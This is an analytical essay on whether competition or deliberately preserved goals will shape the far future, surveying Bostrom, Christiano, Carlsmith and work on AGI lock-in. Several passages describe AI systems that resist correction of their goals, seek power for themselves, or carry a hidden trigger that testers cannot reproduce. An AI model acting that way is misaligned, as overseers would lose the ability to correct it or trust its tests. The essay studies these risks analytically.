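In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His work since 2024 does not withdraw the argument, though it supports a singleton less strongly as the remedy. According to Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review of Bostrom's 2024 book, Bostrom still holds that the world must control population across borders because land is finite. Bostrom also warns that some of the coordination may have to happen early, before technology makes it too difficult.

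Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, makes the more practical proposal that companies with shareholders all over the world develop AGI under government rules. He stays neutral on whether there should be one such company or several, and thinks it very unlikely that the United States, China and others would all close their own projects in favour of a joint one. Selection could still operate under this arrangement, since he notes that if one company refuses to sell something harmful but profitable, another may sell it instead. However, it is hard to read the proposal as a change of mind about the long run, because he intends it mainly for the years before full superintelligence, expects that governance may need fundamental changes after that, and says in a preamble that he does not put it forward out of great conviction.

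Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) raises a different doubt. He suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences of powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos, that a superintelligence should perhaps conform to them, and that insisting on human norms at any cost may be unwise. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a discussion of the idea, quotes him as allowing that these beings might be anything from fully unified to "radically multipolar". If they were within reach of Earth and independent of it, no government here would be a singleton by his definition. His most recent paper on the subject, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations to later work.

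### Three ways out instead of one

Assadi accepts much of Bostrom's argument but disputes that only a world government could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could do so by banning practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could also agree to avoid such practices, which Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors.

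A world government could form without one machine racing ahead of all others. Countries might gradually hand power to international bodies, although the existing ones mostly cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a state that seeks a bomb. One country might also conquer the others through a fairly ordinary economic lead. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15 percent to something like 95.

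However, a state's control can exceed its share of economic output. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A few such weapons could keep a much richer power from ruling everyone.

Assadi takes an example of coordination without a ruler from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules. Nations have similarly coordinated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

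Agreements between rival powers are harder because neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the stronger country 60 percent of the disputed territory, but that territory would make it even stronger, and it could then demand more. Assadi mentions some possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country loses if it cheats, or robots that both sides build to enforce the treaty.

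Building such robots with an adversary would be risky. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert readers but would pass fake warheads as real. The winning program could accept an object with only a tiny amount of nuclear material. Some writers expect AGI systems to solve the problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because systems built like today's neural networks may be no better at reading their own code than people are at reading their own brains.

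Coordination that covered every important practice and could not break down would arguably be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, which includes stable alliances. Defence is the more distinctive addition. It challenges the step in Bostrom's argument where the faster-growing neighbour wins, because a state that nobody can invade can survive even if it is poor.

Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which would protect whoever held them by then. A patient enough group might compete hard until it was safe and only then start to live by its own values. But defence protects only what a group already has, and while the islanders stayed where they were, farmers took most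 of the world's good land.

### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns the three exits into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. For illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 60 percent chance that coordination fails without one, and a 50 percent chance that defence offers no refuge if both are missing. The chance that all three fail is then 18 percent. Someone who gave each of these three exits an 80 percent chance of being available when the earlier ones were not would get 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A person therefore has to be quite confident about several exits, or extremely confident about one, to dismiss the possibility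 that all three fail.

These figures leave out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems first. If that chance were 20 percent, the 18 percent figure would fall to 14.4 percent.

The result is a lower bound because an exit can exist without anyone taking it, as when a world government lets competition continue. But the formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three exits are missing. If it were only 70 percent likely in that case, the bound would fall from 18 percent to 12.6 percent. Anyone who thinks that agents can compete for a very long time without changing their values has reason to reject this assumption, and the bound could then be close to zero.

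The conditional probabilities are also easy to get wrong. If AI systems could not prove their intentions to one another, both treaties and a voluntary world government would be harder to achieve, so the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. By contrast, the failure of conquest makes it more likely that defence is easy, because strong defences prevent conquest.

### Collapse, tyranny and escape

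A singleton would have to last, and no state has ever ruled the whole world even briefly. If a world government had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. Bostrom thinks surveillance and control of people's minds might make a singleton permanently stable, but this is a guess about technology that does not exist. Assadi cites Hanson's contrary suggestion that a world government might decay without competitors, since organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age.

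A singleton could also form too late, because competition may change what people and machines value before anyone gains the power to stop it. Assadi points out that even if a singleton formed after centuries of such change and preserved its values perfectly, competition would already have helped shape those values.

Bostrom concedes the objection about tyranny more openly than any other. Even in 2004 he warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he left open whether anyone should try to create one. When a single country adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and better ideas may come in from abroad. None of these corrections would work under a singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a totalitarian world state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that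 stagnation might even help it stay in power. The lack of rivals that lets a singleton resist selection would also make a bad one hard to remove. This is a strong reason not to want a singleton, but it does not count against the claim that one could stop selection.

Space settlement poses a difficulty for the claim because, by Bostrom's definition, a government of Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies exist within reach. Schwitzgebel thinks a single lineage that copied itself exponentially would be enough to restart the competition, so a singleton could not let even one escape its control.

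Bostrom's answer is to give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that all descendants must share the desire. This is in tension with his case against prevention, where he doubted that anyone could foresee how minds would change as they learned and grew. Keeping colonists loyal is somewhat easier, because they need to keep only one desire rather than a whole character, and loyal colonies could police disloyal ones. A singleton could also delay large-scale settlement until it trusted its methods. Rival powers would find it much harder to wait, because whoever left first could claim the most territory.

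## The argument that patient agents keep their goals under competition

Bostrom's case for a singleton assumes that minds with tastes that take many resources to satisfy grow more slowly than minds without them. Christiano disputes this because minds that care about the distant future could keep their share of resources by putting off what they enjoy. Music lovers, for example, could work as hard as their rivals now in order to have music later. If he is right, the strong reading of the claim could be true even in a world of many rival powers.

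### Three impacts of machine intelligence

Christiano posted the essay on three impacts to the blog Rational Altruist in August 2014, though one reprint gives 2013. The first impact is much faster economic growth, because machines could do research and build more machines, so the workforce could grow faster than the human population. The second is a steep fall in wages once machines can do every job as well as people. Christiano thinks both are likely and would be good for people overall, and that people could still be rich if they owned some of the machines.

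The third impact is that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future, because AI could add other goals. This would not be a shift of control from evolution to goals, since in Christiano's view human goals already stand out among the forces that shape the world and have few rivals. He expects that if people survive for the long run, the world will look basically the way they want it to.

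Christiano uses PepsiCo as an example. Today it would be surprising if the company controlled 30 percent of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about, because PepsiCo is a group of people whom the law obliges to act in the interest of other people. A PepsiCo managed by machines might just maximise profit. This could be useful to society, since companies make money by selling things people want, but Christiano sees no value in profit for its own sake. Society might require the company to seek profit only where this served human interests. He thinks such a rule would be complicated and doesn't predict whether it would work.

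People might not try very hard to prevent this. Christiano suspects that most people don't much care whether the agents who hold resources share their long-term values. Machines could also plausibly argue that they deserve equal moral standing, and a tolerant society would hesitate to take away their property or rights.

He still considers this speculative third impact the easiest of the three to prevent by coordination. Stopping growth, or keeping people in jobs that machines could do, would require large sacrifices from living people, while restricting the goals of machines would require much smaller ones.

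### Why competition might favour patience

Christiano argued in 2013 that competition need not eliminate all but the most competitive goals. If it did, rival goals would matter little in the long run. But if one agent wanted to fill the universe with happy people and another wanted to fill it with copies of itself, the first would be foolish to start making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. It would gather resources and defend itself as its rival did, or join others in stopping the rival, and turn to happiness later. Until then the two would behave alike, so competition would not favour either.

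In Bostrom's scenario, minds bent on growth start with 1 percent of resources and take over because their holdings grow slightly faster than everyone else's. If everyone else postponed their pleasures and invested just as much, those minds would instead stay at 1 percent.

According to Christiano, animals have never done this because they don't work backwards from an outcome thousands of years away to what they should do today, and because evolution could only give them drives, such as hunger and lust, that led them to multiply without understanding why. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand more readily than those that would need to reason their way to it.

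The other explanation is that people can't copy their values reliably. Children form their own values. A charitable foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, and its values gradually drift back towards those of the population it hires from. Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles by producing agents that plan over very long periods and can decide what their successors will want.

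But selection would continue. Investors who spend less of their returns end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the government of the next century will use their influence to shape it while others pursue quick victories. As Christiano puts it, "what natural selection selects for is patience". People's preferences about their own near-term lives would gradually lose influence to preferences about society in the distant future.

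Competition would therefore still favor some values over others at first, because how much an agent cares about the future is part of its values. Most people's wishes today are about their own near future, so competition could remove much of what humans currently want before it stopped selecting among values. The patience argument applies to a goal only if some agent wants that goal achieved in the distant future.

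### Do the patient really win?

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) divides Christiano's argument into three premises and challenges each. The first is that the people who care most about the future will have disproportionate influence over it. The second is that these people's values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, by Christiano's own standards. The third is that the future will be good if people with such values shape it.

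Crawford tests the argument with the replicator equation, a standard tool for describing how the make-up of a population changes:

dx/dt = x(f − F)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and F is the average rate across the population. A group gains share whenever it spreads faster than average. If people who care about the long run and have good values start at 1 percent, and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year against 1 for everyone else, they reach about 10 percent in 5 years and 60 percent in 10. Crawford writes that a 10 percent advantage would take the group from 1 to 5 percent within 7 years, but the equation gives about 17.

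The result changes when the population includes fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something terrible. In Crawford's example, they start at 0.2 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The group with good values rises to just over 20 percent, then declines as the fanatics overtake it.

Crawford doesn't claim that any fanatical group would keep such an advantage for long. Careful altruism may appeal to more people in peaceful times, and its supporters may be better at cooperating and using technology. Fanatics tend to recruit well in a crisis, when a simple story and a strong group identity are attractive. They may also seize power with few followers. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to put precise probabilities on these outcomes.

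The difference in rates counts against decoupling because it means that some values spread faster than others among equally patient people. A fanatic's victory alone would not count against it, since somebody's goals would still have won. In Crawford's examples, the faster spread comes largely from recruitment. Recruitment might matter less if machines held most of the power and their makers chose the machines' goals, although an ideology could still win over the makers.

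The challenge to the first premise is more direct. Christiano called the growing influence of patient agents "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future". Crawford replies that people who care about the long run have reasons to hesitate before drastic action, since they worry about unforeseen consequences and about having the wrong values. Someone with only short-term aims may reshape institutions without such worries. A ruler who wanted only a comfortable life in office could therefore determine the distant future by accident. Christiano appears not to have published a reply.

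### Leaving the competition to machines

Christiano's later essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, applies the idea to people who don't yet know what they want. Its two characters, Alice and Bob, are rivals who want time to think, learn and settle their disagreements. They could agree to stop competing in the meantime, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage later. They could also keep competing and plan to think afterwards, but years of competition would change them.

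AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would give Alice and Bob another option. The systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep Alice and Bob safe. Once Alice and Bob had decided what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the gains. They would lose little by staying out of the contest themselves, because their own efforts would be tiny compared with their machines' efforts.

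This argument holds only if Alice can build competitive AI systems that share her values. If the most competitive systems seek power for themselves, she has to build such systems to keep up with Bob, and they will compete with her too. The values that capable AI systems tend to have would then prevail.

Persuasion is a problem even with aligned systems. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each could use the conversation to manipulate the other, and whoever became smarter first would be better at it. They could think separately for a long time, but they would learn less. Christiano doubts that anyone can completely separate thinking from competition here.

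He also worries about losing the discipline of competition. A community that reasons badly normally loses ground to others, but if its machines protected its wealth, it could devote vast resources to a mistake. Replying to the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that good habits of reasoning spread after the European Enlightenment largely because societies adopted them under threat of conquest or to match their rivals' living standards. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift like fashions in clothing. Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by reasoning badly. Christiano guesses about 20 percent, and thinks competition might prevent perhaps a quarter of that loss.

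Asked in the discussion about a race to settle space, Christiano says he expects strong global coordination before it begins. Each year of waiting would lose only roughly a billionth of the future's value, but he isn't sure a pause would last long enough for human beings, who think slowly. His best guess, which he holds weakly, is that agreements reached quickly would protect people who took years or decades to decide. His argument removes the need for a single ruler in principle, but the future he describes still depends on rivals making and keeping agreements.

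### Strategies that some agents cannot copy

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can match any competitor by copying its methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, thinks it may well be false in important ways. He considers it settled that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced machines, but human values could still remain influential through the machines' work. Similarly, parents who are not good at fighting can protect their children by hiring a security guard.

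He also distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from races that leave everyone worse off. Suppose two powers each own half of a galaxy and can burn any part of their half to compete for a second galaxy, which they will divide in proportion to what each burns. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each does best by burning half of what it owns. Together they destroy half of the first galaxy and split the second equally. The race is very wasteful, but it doesn't change the relative influence of the two powers' values, and both would welcome an agreement to avoid it.

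Carlsmith worries most about agents that would refuse such an agreement. He calls them locusts, though he comes to regret the word. They want to expand and consume as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. In the example, a locust would burn everything it owned. Its rival would do best to burn about 41 percent of its own half, which would leave the locust with 71 percent of the second galaxy.

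The locust's advantage is so large partly because the example ends after one galaxy. If there were many more beyond it, a patient rival would burn far more at the start, since its share of all the later galaxies would depend on how much it burned then. The two would behave differently only near the end of the race. The race would end because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. A long-term goal also wouldn't slow a spacecraft much. If the instructions for what to do after the race reduced its speed by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over a journey of 10 billion light years.

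Some of Carlsmith's acquaintances are optimistic for reasons like these, and because they expect defence to be easier than attack in space. He is surprised that anyone is confident that defence would be easier. If attack were easier, a patient agent could not stop competing once the galaxies had been divided. It would have to keep building weapons for as long as the locust did, and the locust would not want to stop.

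Other agents may be unable to copy a winning strategy because of what they value. An agent that refuses to lie cannot use a strategy that depends on lying. One that wants to prevent suffering cannot postpone that goal if the most competitive methods cause suffering now, and one that protects biological humans has to defend something fragile.

Caring about what happens after a defeat can also be a weakness. Suppose a careful power values its own victory at 100, its rival's victory at 70 and the destruction of both at 0. Its ruthless rival values its own victory at 100 and anything else at 0. Each has an even chance of winning if neither attacks, but whichever attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying both. The ruthless power will attack, because it can expect 60 from attacking and only 50 if neither attacks. The careful power can expect 42 if it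 waits for the attack, 60 if it attacks first and 70 if it surrenders. It therefore surrenders, even though the two are equally strong and equally patient.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a lot of control over competition, at least enough to stop anyone from creating locusts. He finds this frightening and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. Such control would also restore part of Bostrom's remedy, with the same danger of tyranny.

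He is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and consciousness might come with that intelligence. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge likewise points out that human values came out of Malthusian competition. These points are reasons to fear continued selection less, but they don't suggest that it would end.

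### The cost of checking successors

The patience argument also assumes that an agent can rely on its successors to want what it wants. Working now so that there will be music in a million years is pointless if the machines in charge by then no longer care about music. Preventing that change may take resources, and some values may take more to preserve than others.

Suppose two agents start with equal resources and grow at the same rate, but one wants music and the other wants paperclips. Each will always have half of the total. Now suppose the music lover spends a small part of its resources every year on checking that its successors still love music, while the other agent doesn't care what its successors want and spends nothing on checking. The table shows the music lover's share of the total.

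| Cost of checking | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 26.8% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% every year | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% every year | 49.8% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 10% once | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

Skipping the checks wouldn't help the music lover. If 0.5 percent of its resources passed each year to successors with other goals, less than 1 percent would still serve music after a thousand years. An agent with a definite goal should run checks whenever they use fewer resources than it would otherwise lose to successors with other goals. It would still lose ground to an agent that didn't mind which successors held power.

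The central objection to decoupling is that, although pleasure-seekers can match hard workers by postponing their pleasures, they must also use resources to keep their values intact while they wait. Agents who don't mind what their successors value don't need to use resources this way. One defender of this objection, writing in 2022, thought it at least 30 percent likely that competition would go on shaping values indefinitely.

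An agent's goals might change through new experiences as well as when it builds new machines. It might avoid such experiences, as some religious people avoid books that could weaken their faith, and so learn less than its rivals. It might also hesitate to send out copies of itself in case they rebelled. Many countries have lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's culture. A country too cautious to found colonies might have had less influence.

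An agent that took no care at all might also do badly, because its successors might not bother to expand. Selection would therefore probably favour some intermediate amount of care. Carelessness would help most where there was unclaimed territory or a new kind of technology to exploit, because speed matters most there.

Those who expect decoupling reply that the effort of checking successors would become trivial. A civilisation able to take stars apart could check each successor many times over, and would have good reason to, since a successor with different goals might attack it. Most of the effort would go into working out how to do the checks, which needs doing only once. Any AI with a definite goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips, would also refuse to build a successor whose only goal was to multiply. Such an agent would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from human developers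 who made one by mistake.

But checking a successor may get harder as fast as agents get better at it. A superintelligence could perhaps check a mind of human ability in five minutes, but its successor would be at least as capable as itself. If Assadi is right that systems built like today's neural networks may be unable to read their own code, a superintelligence would face much the same alignment problem that human researchers face now. Even if this difficulty eventually disappeared, selection could already have changed which values held power during the early years, when designs were changing fastest.

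The table shows why the two sides can disagree completely about a small loss. Losing 10 percent once does less harm over 10,000 years than losing 0.01 percent every year. Agents can survive a recurring loss only if it shrinks quickly enough. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every century, the music lover's share would fall to about 19 percent and stay there. Since exact copies are easy to verify, the loss would depend mostly on how often agents had to replace themselves with something new.

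## The engineering case that goals could be kept for millions of years

Checking successors takes resources that an agent could use for something else, so it needs a reason to do it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason that applies to almost any goal. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal in the future if its future self still has that goal, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it finds a better method.

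Software might prioritize keeping its goals over its own survival. If a program's goal is for there to be more music, deleting the program does little to set back that goal as long as an exact copy carries on. The goal would suffer much more if the program survived but began pursuing paperclips instead.

Whether an agent acts on this reason depends on its design. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess program that finds a way to rewrite its own goal so that every outcome counts as a perfect score. Suppose it would win 60 of its next 100 games if it kept its goal, but only 5 if it rewrote it, because it would no longer need to play well to get a perfect score. An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have by then expects a score of 100 from the change, so it rewrites the goal. An agent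 that judges by its present goal but doesn't foresee the effect on its play expects 60 wins either way and might make the change by accident. An agent that judges by its present goal and foresees the effect compares 5 wins with 60 and keeps the goal.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of this last kind makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time. The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each change would do. Such an agent would also resist its designers if they wanted to correct a wrong goal they had given it.

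Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it never involves failing to take the steps required for a goal the agent has. If they are right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will guard its goals. But the engineering case requires only that people could build machines that will.

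Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others would trust it, or change its goals because others had preferences about them. It might want to become a different sort of agent, as some people want to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal that used a lot of memory and rarely affected its decisions. Some of these exceptions would allow competition to shape goals again. If agents with certain goals got better deals from their trading partners, others would have a reason to adopt those goals, and the most profitable goals might become the most common.

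Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a machine with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could use to count the grains of sand on a beach or to cure diseases. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that giving a machine a chosen goal could still be hard. If the thesis is true, the values that last could be almost anything, and much would depend on who chose them.

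### Storing values

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, because no detailed technical report supported it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing analysis. In it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide the problem into storing a set of values, carrying them out without drift, and preventing anyone or anything from disrupting the institution that carries them out. They consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid and are less certain about drift.

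Writing preserves values poorly because it records so little. The people who wrote the Bible left a text, but nobody can ask them what they would think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an uploaded human mind, or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the people whose values it was meant to preserve.

Digital data can be copied exactly, and spare copies can be used to correct errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the probability falls to about 0.001 percent.

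These results depend heavily on whether errors in different copies are independent. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the errors have a common cause that corrupts every copy at once.

| Copies | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

Extra copies soon stop helping, because no number of them can push the failure rate below the 0.1 percent that they all share.

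In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He assumed that computers would run the whole time, that people or machines would replace them as they wore out, and that each bit had about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. An unprotected bit would have a 0.4 percent chance of lasting that long. If the system kept three copies of every bit and reset them each day to the majority value, the petabyte would still pick up a million or so errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99 percent chance of surviving without any errors. Keeping five such stores in different places, in case of earthquakes and careless deletions, would take 25 times the original storage.

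The economist Philip Trammell asked whether a civilisation that spent 96 percent of its storage on spare copies would be weaker than its rivals. Finnveden thought it would be if all its data needed this protection, but that the disadvantage would be small if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. Storage needs would therefore probably not put a patient agent far behind a careless one.

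### Carrying them out without drift

Preserving data does not by itself preserve values. Error correction keeps a file unchanged and makes a program run correctly, but it does not prevent changes that result from running the program correctly. A system that pursues a goal has to learn, and learning may change its goals or how it understands its instructions. Suppose a law gives every person one vote, and minds later become able to copy themselves and merge. The law's text could survive unchanged without settling how many votes two merged copies should have.

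The problem would be much smaller if designers could store an AI system's goals in a file separate from the rest of its thinking. The system could then learn freely while error correction protected the file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the same may be true of AGI, and they suggest several remedies for that case.

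The simplest way to prevent drift is to reset systems often to a state that the institution has already tested. This is easy with software, but an AI doing research would discover very little if it lost everything it had learned each day. Copies that had learned less, and so had less opportunity to drift, would therefore supervise the systems with long tasks.

For important decisions, the institution could start an untouched copy of the original system and ask it to judge. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. The institution could also start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss the case and vote. If one copy had drifted at random, the others would outvote it. If the copies' answers depended on the order of the evidence,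 the institution would know that the case was unclear.

However, a judge restored after ten thousand years would have to learn how the world had changed, and this learning could alter its values. Voting among copies removes random drift but not mistakes that every copy tends to make.

In the online discussion, Wei Dai gives an example of such a mistake. A civilisation wants to create as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument seems convincing only because of a flaw in the way all the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the design actually produces something else. Copies of the same system would all approve the design, so more votes would only make the civilisation more confident in it. This is the shared error in the table.

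Finnveden replied that reviewers with different designs and backgrounds might notice the flaw. A civilisation afraid of drift could also be "unreasonably conservative" and allow a few systems to work on technology and none to do anything like philosophy. Dai doubted that anyone could separate the two so neatly, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was feasible. If the only way to keep a goal stable lost 99 percent of the value the universe could have had, few people would want to use it.

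Tests could miss some kinds of disloyalty. A system might behave well until someone showed it the factors of a certain enormous number, and testers who couldn't calculate those factors could never reproduce that situation. The institution could supervise a system whenever it received an unprecedented input, or look for hidden intentions in its internal computations. The second method depends on how well future researchers can interpret such systems.

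Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift that it wanted to eliminate. One reason is that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and the institution could use slow, expensive checks because it could ban competing systems that skipped them. This reason applies only to an institution that already dominates the world. An agent with rivals would have to spend resources on checks while its rivals grew, the same disadvantage that threatened the music lovers under competition.

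### Preventing disruption

The last part of the argument assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution would be a singleton, or close to one.

Past governments fell to invaders, rebels and their own soldiers, or changed when their leaders died. An institution run by loyal AI systems that didn't age would avoid most of this. It is unclear how much ageing has mattered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Separately, a regime that depended on loyal machines instead of human soldiers could not be brought down by soldiers changing sides.

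Natural disasters would be less dangerous to machines than to people. The worst volcanic eruptions and most large asteroid impacts threaten civilisation mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail. Machines could run on nuclear power for a few years. They also could not catch biological diseases.

But even tiny risks add up over a million years. Ord put the chance that a natural disaster destroys humanity's future at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or roughly one in a million per year. As with a world government, if the institution faced a risk of overthrow of that size every year, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. A 90 percent chance would require a yearly risk of about one in ten million, and a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years would require about one in ten billion.

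Nobody could confirm such low risks by watching the institution work. With a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure each year, it would have a 99 percent chance of surviving its first century but almost no chance of lasting a million years. Confidence in its stability would have to come from understanding how it could fail.

The institution could in principle assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent eight chips that together might match the computing power of a human brain. Watching eight billion people around the clock would therefore have cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would cut this to 7 trillion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that the price has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this would take about 8 to 26 years if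 the trend continued. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology. Stagnation would be harder to sustain for longer than that, because complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, and the civilisation would need enough technology to leave. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if aliens did not interfere. More cautiously, they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20 percent that this is feasible.

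That figure is not a forecast. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that such an institution was feasible, and a 10 percent chance that anyone would build it if it was, would put the chance of goals being kept this way at 2 percent. The paper gives one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in. If a society has even a small fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. But extinction and permanent disunity are also such states, so this reason doesn't favour a future governed by anyone's goals.

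### Designed minds and settled stars

MacAskill adds two ways values could last without an institution that watches everyone. Once people can design their successors, a ruler might not need to suppress dissent, because the population could consist of beings made to approve of the regime. Lock-in could also happen without a ruler. Moral views may have improved partly because children grew up to disagree with their parents, and that disagreement might end if parents could choose their children's values.

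People might also be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious believer could choose to become so certain that no evidence would weaken their faith, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks social pressure might spread such choices well beyond extremists. A preference would be especially hard to undo if it included a wish to keep it.

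A society could even lock in its values without meaning to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how norms might change in populations that use AI frequently. They highlight a risk of lock-in if AI systems stay aligned with a fixed set of values while people's values change. Their results come from equations and simulations, so they show how this could happen but not how often it would.

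Space settlement could make values last without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first can keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. Settlement could therefore begin soon after an intelligence explosion, and the division of power at that moment could become permanent.

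Strong defence would protect the settlers' values from conquest, but it would not make the settlers agree or stop each group's values from drifting. Competition could also decide who got the stars. If everyone could keep whatever they reached first, the fastest groups would take the most, and defence would preserve the result of that race. Auctioning the stars would favour whoever was richest at the time. If competition has already chosen the goals, strong defence doesn't support the idea that goals rather than selection shape the future.

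MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" is a partial answer to the problem of small risks that add up. A government might start with only enough control to stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, regardless of the period's length. Seventeen periods cover more than a million years, and the government has about a 42 percent chance of surviving them all. If the risk also halves with each period, its chance of never losing power is about 90 percent. The argument works if rulers learn to secure longer and longer periods, but success over ten years would be weak evidence that they could secure a thousand.

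### Hanson's objections

Hanson's *Overcoming Bias* post "MacAskill on Value Lock-In" (2022) replies to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, made in the book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can all last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it changes and decays.

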